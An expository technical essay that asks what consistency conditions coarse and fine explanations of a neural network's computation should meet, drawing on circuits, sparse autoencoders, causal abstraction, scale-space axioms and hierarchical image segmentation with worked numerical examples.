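# Consistency conditions for explanations of AI behaviour given at several levels of granularity

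## What does it mean to explain one computation at several levels?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the arithmetic inside it. An explanation of how a language model produces its answer from a given sentence may have a dozen large parts or several thousand small ones. Consistency conditions are rules that a coarse and a fine explanation should satisfy if both are to count as true of the same computation. Interpretability has no standard set of them. Researchers in image analysis, clustering theory and causal modelling have worked out strict rules for similar problems, but how well those rules carry over to interpretability is an open question.

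A level of granularity, or level, is a choice of how finely to divide a computation. A unit is whatever an explanation at that level treats as a single part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes neurons, features, circuits and populations of neurons among the possible units, and advises researchers to treat the choice as a hypothesis to test. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises researchers for typically picking a level because earlier studies used it, without asking what follows from the choice.

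### The units inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. That running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a channel that all parts of the model share: each part takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If h is the vector that arrives at a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer does this:

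h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the input vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore examine each contribution separately.

Attn is the attention block. It consists of several attention heads side by side, each of which moves information between token positions, and their outputs add up. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block that works on each position by itself:

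MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Neurons are the entries of the inner vector σ(W₁h′ + b₁), and there are typically four times as many of them as entries in the residual stream. But *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library in which an "MLP neuron" is by default one entry of the residual stream, where the block takes its input and adds its output. The user has to change an option to get the inner entries that most researchers mean.

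Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. The leading explanation for this, still a hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the representations overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as directions that involve many neurons. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things called "features", and attributes this varied usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

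The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Bz

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of B is the direction that goes with it. Together the latents make up the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

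‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A popular variant drops λ and keeps only the k largest entries; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k. A latent is only ever a candidate feature, because the formula doesn't take meaning into account, and a person or another language model has to work out what the latent might stand for from the texts on which it fires.

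### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's units that researchers think produces some behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features. The best-known test case is indirect object identification. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", a good model continues with "Mary". Researchers measure the behaviour by the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

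To find out whether a given head matters, they run the model on this clean sentence and on a corrupted one in which the names have changed places, so that "John" is the right continuation. Then they repeat the clean run but overwrite the head's output with its value from the corrupted run. This is activation patching, and the effect of a set of units S is the drop in the score M:

s(S) = M(clean run) − M(clean run with S overwritten)

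Ablation is a cruder form of patching in which the replacement is zero or an average value. A search method called ACDC automatically patches the connections between units one at a time and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold τ.

Testing a whole circuit turns the procedure round. The researcher keeps the circuit, overwrites everything outside it, and asks how much of the behaviour is left:

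F = (M(circuit only) − M(corrupted run)) / (M(clean run) − M(corrupted run))

A value of 1 means that the circuit suffices for the behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. Knocking out the circuit and leaving the rest intact tests whether the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. Small circuits seldom pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance, and that units outside it may still handle edge cases. Results also depend on the replacement values. According to Seth and colleagues, switching from one kind of ablation to another can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A comparison between a coarse circuit and a fine one should therefore use the same kind of replacement for both, because otherwise a disagreement may have nothing to do with levels.

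### Leaving out and lumping together

A small network makes it easier to see what "coarser" can mean. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe one with six units that returns the larger of two positive numbers. X1 and X2 are the inputs. Three middle units compute

Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1), Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)

and the output is Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3). Two runs show it at work:

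| X1, X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

One way to simplify is to leave parts out, which in mathematical terms means taking a subset. Suppose that only inputs with X1 larger than X2 are of interest. Y2 is then always zero, and a circuit without it explains the behaviour perfectly. On the inputs 3 and 5, though, the circuit gives ½(0 + 8) = 4, and the right answer is 5. What remains after leaving parts out is as detailed as ever, and it holds only for the cases that the researcher had in mind. (There is a gentler form, which Geiger and colleagues call marginalization. They drop Y3 from the description but hand its work to a direct link from the inputs, so that Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + X1 + X2). Every output stays correct, and one intermediate step disappears from view.)

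The other way is to lump parts together, or take a quotient. Y1 and Y2 together measure the gap between the inputs, so Geiger and colleagues merge them into a single unit Y* whose value is the pair (Y1, Y2). This account covers all inputs but no longer describes how Y* works inside. They then merge values too, so that Y* becomes 1 if X1 is at least as large as X2 and 0 otherwise, and the output becomes Y*·X1 + (1 − Y*)·X2. This shortens the description to finding which number is larger and passing it on.

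Most circuits in the literature are coarse in two ways. A circuit of attention heads, for example, leaves out most of the model and treats each head it keeps as a single unit.

Four settings control how coarse an explanation is, in different ways. The type of unit determines how components are grouped. In the *CircuitKIT* library, the user sets this with a single option, choosing either one score per head or MLP block or one score per neuron, and the library computes the two sets separately rather than adding up one to get the other. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead searches over blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimisation. The attribution threshold (τ in ACDC) determines what is left out. So does sparsity (set by λ or k), which limits how many latents can help describe any one activation. Dictionary size affects how specific the latents are,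 with larger dictionaries usually giving more specific ones. When one latent in a small dictionary seems to reappear as several in a larger one, this is called feature splitting, but the two dictionaries are trained separately and nothing in the loss links them.

In some of these settings, the explanations nest by construction. Every neuron sits in exactly one MLP block. If a researcher scores all connections once and then raises the threshold, each smaller circuit lies inside the larger ones. ACDC does not guarantee this nesting, because it tests each connection in a graph that it has already pruned, so an early deletion can change the result of a later test.

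### Marr's levels are something else

Cognitive science uses "levels" in another sense. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates them as questions. What is the goal of the computation? By what algorithm, and with what representations, does the system reach it? How does the hardware carry out the algorithm? For the toy network, the answers might be that it returns the larger number, adds half the gap to half the sum to do so, and uses weights of 1 and −1 on some chip.

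These are different questions, and each can have a coarse or a fine answer. Vilas and colleagues call the two kinds of level "orthogonal". Their example is factual recall, where the task is to complete the triple (France, capital, ?). A candidate algorithm raises the scores of anything associated with France, with capitals, or with the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest. Stored pairs of patterns and associated information could raise the scores, and MLP blocks could hold the pairs. In their scheme, the choice between neurons, circuits and larger modules arises only at this last stage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead take the bottom level to be matrix multiplication on hardware, about which they think there is little left to learn, and place interpretability at the two levels above. On either reading, moving from heads to neurons gives a more detailed answer to the same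 question.

In Marr's scheme, a coarse account can match a model's outputs but describe a different algorithm. For example, adding half the sum of two numbers to half the gap between them always gives the same output as finding the larger number and passing it on, but these are different algorithms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly distinguish an explanation that matches a model's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. By that standard, the last merge in the toy network, from pairs of numbers to a 1 or 0, changed the algorithm, although it seemed only to drop detail.

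### Three demands

One might first require the groups in a family of explanations to nest, so that each group in the fine account sits inside a single group of the coarse account. Suppose the fine grouping is {X1, X2}, {Y1, Y2}, {Y3}, {Z}. A coarser grouping that puts all three Y's together respects it, but {X1, X2, Y1}, {Y2, Y3}, {Z} does not, because it separates Y1 from Y2. Nesting matters to an auditor who has time to read only the coarse account and wants to open the one part that looks suspicious. If the groups nest, the auditor can find the whole mechanism in that part, but otherwise half of it may lie in a part the auditor has already cleared.

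Boundaries between groups should also stay the same when someone repeats the analysis with a new random seed or a fresh sample of prompts. Strict nesting doesn't ensure this, because it guarantees only that every boundary in the coarse account also appears in the fine one. Stability matters to engineers who act on the results. The *CircuitKIT* library lets users prune or retrain the individual neurons in a circuit, and if a second run finds a different circuit, the same procedure changes different neurons. Seth and colleagues therefore measure the overlap between circuits from different samples, dividing the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The coarse account may still hold when the overlap between neurons is low. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carried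 it out changed.

The last demand is that the levels do not contradict each other, above all about what would happen if someone intervened. An auditor who has only the coarse account will use it to decide which part to switch off, and needs the real network to respond as that account implies. The toy network shows how easily two levels can disagree. If we run it on 3 and 5 but patch in the values of Y1 and Y2 from the run on 5 and 3, which are 2 and 0, the six-unit network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5. The account that merges the two units but keeps their values also gives 5. In the shortest account, the same swap sets Y* to 1, so the output is X1, which is 3. Geiger and colleagues present that account as an exact abstraction of the network, but although it matches the network on every ordinary input, it fails under this swap. Causal abstraction, the theory their example is meant to illustrate,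 defines a faithful coarse account as one that agrees with the network under such interventions.

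## What does scale-space theory demand of coarser and coarser descriptions?

Researchers in image analysis faced the problem of levels in photographs and stated it as a short list of axioms. A picture of a tree shows leaves at one degree of sharpness and a crown at another, and a program that has to find objects of unknown size can't tell in advance which degree to use. Many programs therefore kept a pyramid, a stack of smaller and smaller copies of the image. *Linear scale-space* (Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny, 1994) shows that this method can introduce false edges. If a program shrinks a brain scan to a fifth of its width and height and then enlarges it by repeating pixels, the result has sharp edges at regular distances that correspond to nothing in the brain.

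In *Scale-Space Filtering*, Witkin (1983) replaced the stack with a continuous family of blurred signals. He blurred a one-dimensional signal, such as the brightness along a line, by every possible amount and treated the amount of blur as a second coordinate. He could then follow each feature as the blur grew. With Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring values with bell-shaped weights, features disappeared but new ones never appeared.

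Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, extended the idea to two dimensions and made it a requirement. Every feature at a coarse level must have an origin at a finer level, although fine details may vanish without trace. Image analysts call this "causality", but it has nothing to do with interventions, and "no-new-structure rule" is a clearer name. From 1990 Lindeberg worked out the theory for images made of pixels. (All of them were late. According to *Foundations of scale-space*, Iijima had derived the Gaussian in Japan in the 1960s, but Western researchers missed the work for decades because it was in Japanese.)

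### The axioms

Let f be the original image, T_s the operation that blurs by an amount s, and L(x, s) the brightness at point x after blurring. In *Normative theory of visual receptive fields*, Lindeberg (2017) gives a reason for each axiom.

Linearity means that blurring a mixture of two images gives the same mixture of the two blurred images:

T_s(af + bg) = a·T_s f + b·T_s g

The first stage of vision should make as few irreversible decisions as possible, and a linear operation doesn't favour one kind of structure over another.

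Shift invariance means that it makes no difference whether one moves the image before or after blurring it. If M_d moves an image by a distance d, then

T_s(M_d f) = M_d(T_s f)

Scale-space theory requires shift invariance, which means that an object should look the same wherever it is in the picture. An operation that is both linear and shift-invariant must be a convolution, in which each new value is a weighted sum of old values, with the same weights everywhere.

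The semigroup property concerns blurring in stages. Blurring by s and then by t equals blurring by s + t:

T_t(T_s f) = T_{s+t} f

A program can therefore compute any level from any finer one without going back to the original.

Scale invariance means that an object seen from nearby gets the same description, only larger. If D_c enlarges an image c times, then

T_{c²s}(D_c f) = D_c(T_s f)

The factor is c² because s stands for the square of the blur's width.

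The last axiom, non-enhancement of local extrema, is the exact form of the no-new-structure rule. A local extremum is a point that is brighter, or darker, than everything immediately around it. As the blur grows, bright ones must not get brighter and dark ones must not get darker:

∂L/∂s ≤ 0 at every local maximum

∂L/∂s ≥ 0 at every local minimum

A row of seven pixels is enough to see most of this. Replace each value by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, with zeros beyond both ends, and then do the same again:

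| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred once | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Blurred twice | 0.25 | 1.06 | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 1.56 | 0.38 |

In the first round, for example, the fourth value becomes ¼·4 + ½·1 + ¼·6 = 3. This round merges the two peaks into one, lowers the highest value from 6 to 3.25, and raises the dip between the peaks from 1 to 3. A single blur with the weights 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 would also produce the last row, which illustrates the semigroup property.

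### Why only Gaussian blur is left

These axioms leave almost no choice of smoothing operation. *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2026) derives this from only linearity, shift invariance, the semigroup property, non-enhancement and some technical smoothness conditions. The argument is easiest to follow on a row of pixels.

By the semigroup property, any blur is a long series of tiny ones, so it is enough to know how fast each pixel changes at a given moment. By linearity and shift invariance, that rate is a weighted sum of the pixels around it:

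∂L(x, s)/∂s = Σ_k a_k L(x + k, s)

Now suppose that a pixel two or more steps away had a positive weight. We could then draw a row with a small peak at x and an enormous value at the distant pixel, and the small peak would grow, which non-enhancement forbids. If the weight were negative, an enormous negative value would have the same effect. So only the pixel itself and its two immediate neighbours can count. A flat row has to stay flat, which means that the three weights add up to zero. If left and right also count equally, the weights must be a, −2a and a, and a can't be negative or peaks would grow. Its size only sets the unit in which we measure s, and ½ is the usual choice:

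∂L(x, s)/∂s = ½ [L(x − 1, s) − 2L(x, s) + L(x + 1, s)]

This is the diffusion equation for a row of pixels, and it also describes how heat spreads along a rod. A pixel that is brighter than the average of its neighbours loses brightness, and a darker one gains. One step of size ½ gives exactly the weights ¼, ½, ¼ from the table. If the pixels shrink to points, the equation becomes

∂L/∂s = ½ ∂²L/∂x²

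and its solution is the original signal, averaged with the Gaussian weights

g(x, s) = exp(−x²/2s) / √(2πs)

For an image, the second derivatives in the two directions are added together if the blur treats all directions alike. Without that condition, Lindeberg's result also allows more blur in one direction than in another.

Koenderink had derived the same equation differently. At a maximum, the sum of the second derivatives of brightness is negative, and brightness must not increase with blur, so this sum must have the same sign as the rate at which brightness changes with blur. Maxima could be anywhere in an unknown image, so this must hold at every point. If the blur is to be uniform, the rate is a constant multiple of the sum.

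Scale invariance played no part in either argument, and it can't replace non-enhancement. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny go through what happens if one assumes scale invariance instead, together with linearity, the semigroup property and equal treatment of all positions and directions. A blur of width σ must then shrink a wave of frequency ω by the factor

exp(−|ωσ|^p / 2)

where p can be any positive number. The Gaussian is the case p = 2. With p = 1, the weights have such long tails that a bright spot far away can raise a small peak. A blur can therefore treat all sizes alike and still amplify structure.

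### One dimension and two

Non-enhancement limits the height of each peak. A condition that may seem more natural is that the number of peaks must never go up, and this works for one-dimensional signals. A peak or dip sits wherever the differences between successive values change sign. In the original row the differences are 4, −3, 5 and −6, which change sign three times, once for each of the two peaks and once for the dip. Blurring with ¼, ½, ¼ is the same as averaging neighbouring values in pairs, twice over, and it averages the differences in the same way. The average of two numbers can't have a sign that neither of them had, so averaging never adds a change of sign. After the first of these two rounds, the differences are 2, 0.5, 1, −0.5 and −3, which change sign only once.

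Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny explain that some lopsided filters with exponential weights also pass this test. Singling out the Gaussian requires adding the semigroup property and symmetry.

Koenderink wrote that blurring can't increase the number of extrema in images either, but that is false. The counterexample goes back to Lifshitz and Pizer (1990), in *A Multiresolution Hierarchical Approach to Image Segmentation Based on Intensity Extrema*. If brightness is treated as height, the image has two broad hills, and a narrow ridge climbs steadily from the top of the lower one to the top of the higher one. The lower hill has no peak of its own because the ridge continues uphill from its top. Blurring lowers the ridge much faster than the hills, since the ridge has low ground close by on both sides. Once the ridge has sunk far enough, the top of the lower hill becomes a new maximum.

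A small grid is enough to produce the effect. It has three rows, with zeros everywhere outside them, and the top and bottom rows are the same. The blur uses the weights ¼, ½, ¼ down the columns and then along the rows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom rows | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Middle row | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
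| Middle row, blurred | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

Before blurring, the only peak is the 12. Afterwards there are two, at positions 3 and 7.

According to Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny, no filter that does any smoothing in two or more dimensions can guarantee that the number of extrema never rises. This is why Lindeberg restated the rule in 1990 as non-enhancement. The grid satisfies that rule, since the old peak fell from 12 to 7.1 and the spot where the new one appeared fell from 8 to 5.8. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny also find the new peak quite reasonable, because a narrow ridge is a fine detail and should vanish before a broad hill does. I think they are right. The lower hill was already there before the smoothing, so counting features is a poor test of whether a coarse description has added something that wasn't in the finer one.

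### Edges that move

Blurring also shifts features sideways. In the row of seven pixels, the highest value moves from position 5 to position 4 after two rounds of blurring, even though the original has a dip at position 4. Edges, the places where brightness changes fastest, also move. The steepest fall in the original is between positions 5 and 6. After two rounds, the falls from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equally steep, so the edge has moved half a step to the right.

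For a straight edge, Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny give the speed of this drift as

dx/ds = −½ · (∂⁴L/∂x⁴) / (∂³L/∂x³)

with x measured across the edge. If the brightness profile is symmetrical about the edge, the fourth derivative is zero and the edge stays where it is. Something bright or dark on one side will push it away. The speed has no upper limit. Just before a maximum and a minimum merge, the distance between them shrinks like √(s₀ − s), where s₀ is the blur at which they meet, and they race towards each other. A program that samples the blur at fixed intervals can therefore lose track of a feature.

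Witkin dealt with drift by assuming that points on the same unbroken track through scale space come from the same event in the signal, and that the event's true position is where the track arrives when the blur goes to zero. One can then identify the features that matter at the coarse level and locate them at the fine level. In the example, the track of the surviving peak leads from position 4 back to position 5, where the original value is 6. A reader who relied on the coarse position would have chosen position 4, where the original value is 1.

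In one dimension these tracks also produce a tree. As the blur decreases, edges appear in pairs, and each new pair splits one interval of the signal into three. Witkin found that the intervals that persist over a wide range of blur "tend to leap out at the eye".

Images don't give such a tidy tree. Lifshitz and Pizer tried to divide medical images into nested regions by linking pixels of equal brightness from one blurred version to the next. They found that a point in a region at one level can escape from it at a coarser one, which Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny describe as a serious problem. A family of descriptions can thus satisfy every scale-space axiom without nesting. Because of the drift, it also breaks the fixed-boundary rule from hierarchical segmentation.

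### What the axioms presuppose

None of these works deals with explanations of a trained language model, so we can only infer how far the axioms apply there. The semigroup property requires an ordered scale on which each coarse level follows from the finer ones. Some interpretability methods have such a scale. If a researcher scores all connections once, deleting those below 0.1 and then those below 0.3 leaves the same circuit as deleting everything below 0.3 at once, even though the combined threshold is the larger of the two rather than their sum. Merging neurons into blocks and blocks into larger groups works the same way. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes don't form such a scale, because researchers train them separately.

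Non-enhancement applies only to values that have neighbours, because a local maximum is a value higher than those next to it. Layers and token positions have an order, but the neurons in an MLP block do not. Renumbering the neurons and rearranging the weights to match leaves the block's computation unchanged, but it can change the number of peaks. If the values 0, 0, 4, 1, 6, 0, 0 were the activations of seven neurons, swapping the third and fourth neurons would give 0, 0, 1, 4, 6, 0, 0, which has one peak instead of two.

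A researcher could create neighbours by linking similar units, for instance latents with similar directions. If w_ij ≥ 0 is the strength of the link between units i and j, scores can spread along the links by the rule

∂L_i/∂s = ½ Σ_j w_ij (L_j − L_i)

When a unit scores higher than all the units linked to it, no term in the sum is positive, so its score can't rise. Linearity, the semigroup property and non-enhancement still hold. But the researcher chooses the links, and a different measure of similarity would produce peaks at different units.

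Scale-space methods do carry over to neural networks where the data have a natural order. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator*, built Lindeberg's pixel version of the Gaussian into a network that forecasts time series, and it did better than its competitors in 13 of 16 long-term tests. The amount of blur is learned and can differ from one position to another, so the method is no longer shift-invariant and the derivation above no longer applies. Their general definition of a coarser description requires that two inputs never end up further apart than they began, and that the sum of squared values never grows as the scale is multiplied. Neither condition mentions neighbours, so both could be applied to unordered units, but they are much weaker than the no-new-structure rule. For example, keeping only every tenth value of a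 series satisfies both conditions, yet it makes a wave that repeats every nine steps look like a slow wave that repeats every ninety.

The outputs of a transformer's attention heads add linearly, but the effects of overwriting the heads need not. If two heads do the same job, so that either can stand in for the other, overwriting one changes nothing, but overwriting both destroys the behaviour. Each head then scores 0 on its own, while the pair has a large score. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so a literal version of non-enhancement would rule out the coarse score as an artefact, even though it describes the model correctly.

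Shift and scale invariance have the weakest claim to apply to explanations of AI behaviour. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny defend them for a visual system that has no information yet about the scene, and accept that some other filter should do better on a sufficiently specific task. A circuit explains one specific behaviour, and its parts aren't interchangeable in the way that positions in an image are. A transformer also has preferred sizes, because it is already divided into neurons, heads and blocks. Even a digital image has a preferred size, the distance between pixels, so the argument from scale invariance doesn't carry over to pixel grids with a continuous range of blur.

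Tracing a coarse feature back to its origin would also be useful in interpretability, but Witkin's method relies on unbroken tracks. A researcher who has trained one dictionary of 4,000 latents and another of 32,000 has no levels in between, and must match latents across the gap by some measure of similarity. Image pyramids also have gaps between their levels, and Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny call finding stable links across them a hard problem.

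## What does hierarchical segmentation demand of nested groups?

Image segmentation divides a picture into regions, ideally one for each object. A house can be one region or several, such as a roof, a wall and six windows, so many programs produce several divisions of the same picture, from fine to coarse. These programs output groups, whereas a blur outputs brightness values. This makes segmentation closer to interpretability than blurring is, because we can group neurons or latents without ordering them.

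Xu, Géraud and Najman (2016), in *Hierarchical image simplification and segmentation based on Mumford-Shah-salient level line selection*, write P ⊑ Q if partition P refines partition Q, meaning that the groups of P nest inside those of Q. A hierarchy is a sequence

P₀ ⊑ P₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Pₙ

that begins with the finest partition and ends with everything in one group. Any two groups from any of its levels are either separate or one inside the other, so together they form a tree.

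### Two rules for boundaries

The mathematicians Morel and Solimini proposed a condition for such sequences that they named the strong causality principle. Cardelino, Caselles and colleagues (2013), in *A Contrario Selection of Optimal Partitions for Image Segmentation*, equate it with two requirements together. One is the no-new-structure rule, applied to boundaries: every boundary at a coarse level must have an origin at each finer level. The other is the fixed-boundary rule, by which the boundary must also be in the same place at each finer level. If B(λ) is the set of boundaries at level λ, and higher values mean coarser levels, the two rules amount to

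B(λ₂) ⊆ B(λ₁) whenever λ₁ < λ₂

Gaussian blurring breaks the second rule because it shifts edges between levels, so the regions they bound don't nest. A pixel that an edge passes over belongs to one region at the fine level and to the neighbouring region at the coarse level.

Neurons have no positions, so a boundary between groups of neurons needs another definition. One option is to count every pair of neurons in different groups as a piece of the boundary. The two rules then reduce to refinement, meaning that the fine account must separate any two neurons that the coarse account separates.

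### Trees, distances and maps

A tree of groups becomes more informative if each group has a height. *On the equivalence between hierarchical segmentations and ultrametric watersheds*, by Najman (2010), defines an indexed hierarchy as a tree in which single items have height 0 and every group is higher than the groups inside it. Suppose that a and b merge at height 1, c and d merge at height 2, and all four merge at height 4. The partition at a threshold contains every merge up to and including that height:

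| Threshold | Partition |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | {a, b}, {c}, {d} |
| 3 | {a, b}, {c, d} |
| 4 | {a, b, c, d} |

The heights also define a distance. The distance between two items is the height of the smallest group that contains both, so a is 1 away from b and 4 away from c and d. Such a distance is an ultrametric, which means that any three items p, q and r satisfy

d(p, q) ≤ max{d(p, r), d(r, q)}

This holds because the smallest group containing p and r and the smallest group containing r and q share r, so one lies inside the other. The larger group contains both p and q. It follows that the two largest sides of every triangle are equal. For a, b and c, the sides are 1, 4 and 4.

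Conversely, every ultrametric comes from exactly one indexed hierarchy, a result that Najman credits to Benzécri and Johnson. Ordinary distances don't have this property. If p is 1 from q, q is 2 from r, and p is 3 from r, then a threshold of 2 puts p with q and q with r but keeps p and r apart, which no partition can do. Single linkage, a standard clustering method, resolves such conflicts by lowering the distance between p and r from 3 to 2.

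The saliency map, a third form of the same information, marks each boundary with the height at which it disappears. If a, b, c and d are pixels in a row, the three boundaries between them get the numbers 1, 4 and 2. Erasing all boundaries numbered up to a threshold gives the partition at that threshold.

Unlike the borders in a row, the borders in an image cannot be given arbitrary numbers. Suppose four pixels form a square and the four borders between them are numbered 1, 1, 1 and 3. At threshold 2, the three borders numbered 1 have disappeared and all four pixels are connected, but the border numbered 3 remains as a stub inside the region. Najman proved that the maps without such stubs, which he calls ultrametric watersheds, correspond one to one to hierarchical segmentations. A program can therefore compute the map first and derive the tree from it.

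Najman's theorem requires every region to be connected, meaning that a path within the region joins any two of its pixels. This requirement would be a mistake for neural networks. For example, in the small network that returns the larger of two numbers, Geiger and colleagues merged Y1 and Y2, which have no direct link to each other. The correspondence between trees and ultrametrics doesn't need connected groups, so it applies unchanged to neural networks.

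The dissimilarity between two merged groups isn't always a valid height for the merge. For example, if three points are each 1 away from the others, the first two merge at height 1, and their midpoint can then represent the pair. The third point is only 0.87 from that midpoint, so the larger group gets a lower height than the pair inside it. Soille and Najman (2012), in *On morphological hierarchical representations for image processing and spatial data clustering*, mention a widely used kind of merge tree with this defect. They fix it by numbering the merges in order and using the numbers as heights. This preserves the nesting, but the heights then give only the order of the merges.

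### Choosing where to cut a tree

A threshold cuts a tree at the same height everywhere, but a portrait may need many regions for the face and only one for the wall behind it. Guigues, Cocquerez and Le Men (2006), in *Scale-sets Image Analysis*, therefore allow cuts that go deeper in some branches than in others. They choose the cut that minimises

E_λ = D + λC

where D is the misfit between the groups and the data, C is the complexity of the division, and λ sets the price of complexity. In a common version, D adds up the squared difference between each pixel and the average of its region, and C is the total length of the regions' boundaries.

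For example, a patch of four pixels might have brightness values 1 and 3 in its left column and 4 and 4 in its right. If the columns are separate regions, the left one has average 2 and misfit 1 + 1 = 2, and the right one fits perfectly, so D = 2. Let C be the sum of the regions' half-perimeters (width plus height), so that C = 3 + 3 = 6. Merging the columns gives an average of 3, with D = 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6 and C = 4.

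| λ | Two columns: 2 + 6λ | One region: 6 + 4λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 |

The merge pays once λ exceeds 2. *Hierarchy Construction Schemes within the Scale Set Framework*, by Pruvot and Brun (2007), gives the general formula for this value:

λ⁺ = (D_parent − D_children) / (C_children − C_parent) = (6 − 2) / (6 − 4) = 2

Guigues and his co-authors proved that the best cuts of a given tree nest as λ grows, provided that D and C meet certain conditions. Both must be sums over the regions, so that the best choice in one branch doesn't depend on the others. In addition, C must fall with every merge. Boundary length does, because merging two neighbours removes the border between them. To see why this is enough, compare a region R with any finer division P of it:

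E_λ(P) − E_λ(R) = [D(P) − D(R)] + λ[C(P) − C(R)]

The second bracket is positive, so the difference grows with λ. Once R beats P, it does so at every higher λ, and no merge is ever undone. The same result holds if D rises with every merge, whatever C does. The first bracket is then negative, so R can beat P only if the second is positive, in which case R's lead again grows with λ.

Nesting can fail if a merge lowers D and raises C. Exchanging the numbers in the example gives the two separate columns D = 6 and C = 4, and the merged region D = 2 and C = 6. The merged region is then best below λ = 2 and the separate columns are best above it, so raising the weight on complexity past 2 splits the region.

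The best cuts also depend on the tree. Add a third column with brightness values 3 and 3, and suppose that the tree merges the first two columns before adding the third:

| Division | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate columns | 2 | 9 |
| First two merged | 6 | 7 |
| All merged | 6 | 5 |

The middle division fits no better than the last and is more complex, so it is never the best description. At λ = 1 the best description jumps from three regions to one, and the procedure deletes the middle group from the tree. A level can therefore be a valid part of a tree without being the best description at any value of λ.

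A tree that merges the second and third columns first has a middle division with D = 3 and C = 7, which is the best cut for λ between 0.5 and 1.5. Guigues and his co-authors would find this tree, because they always merge the two neighbours with the lowest λ⁺, which is 0.5 for the second and third columns and 2 for the first and second. Pruvot and Brun report that other ways of building the tree, such as merging more than two regions at a time, can give lower values of E_λ.

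The restriction to one tree is essential. Take a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 4, 6, 10 and 10, let C be the number of regions, and search all possible divisions of the row into connected regions:

| λ | Best division | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {0, 0}, {4, 6}, {10, 10} | 2 | 3 |
| 30 | {0, 0, 4}, {6, 10, 10} | 21.3 | 2 |

Although D rises and C falls with every merge, the coarser division cuts the finer one's middle group in half. The best nested alternative is to merge the middle group with one of its neighbours, which raises the misfit from 21.3 to 27. Each division is the best available for its own complexity penalty, so when researchers optimise each level separately, a failure to nest doesn't prove that one of the levels is wrong.

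### A parameter called "scale"

One of the best-known segmentation programs has a setting that looks like a scale and isn't one. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2004), in *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, start with single pixels and go through the links between neighbouring pixels, from the smallest difference in colour to the largest. At each link, the program merges the regions X and Y on either side if

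Diff(X, Y) ≤ min{Int(X) + k/|X|, Int(Y) + k/|Y|}

Diff is the smallest difference across the border between the two regions. Int is the largest difference across which the program has already merged pixels within a region, and |X| is the number of pixels in X. A larger k lets the program merge regions across larger differences, especially when the regions are small. The documentation of skimage, a Python library for image processing, calls this parameter "scale" and notes that a higher value means fewer and larger segments.

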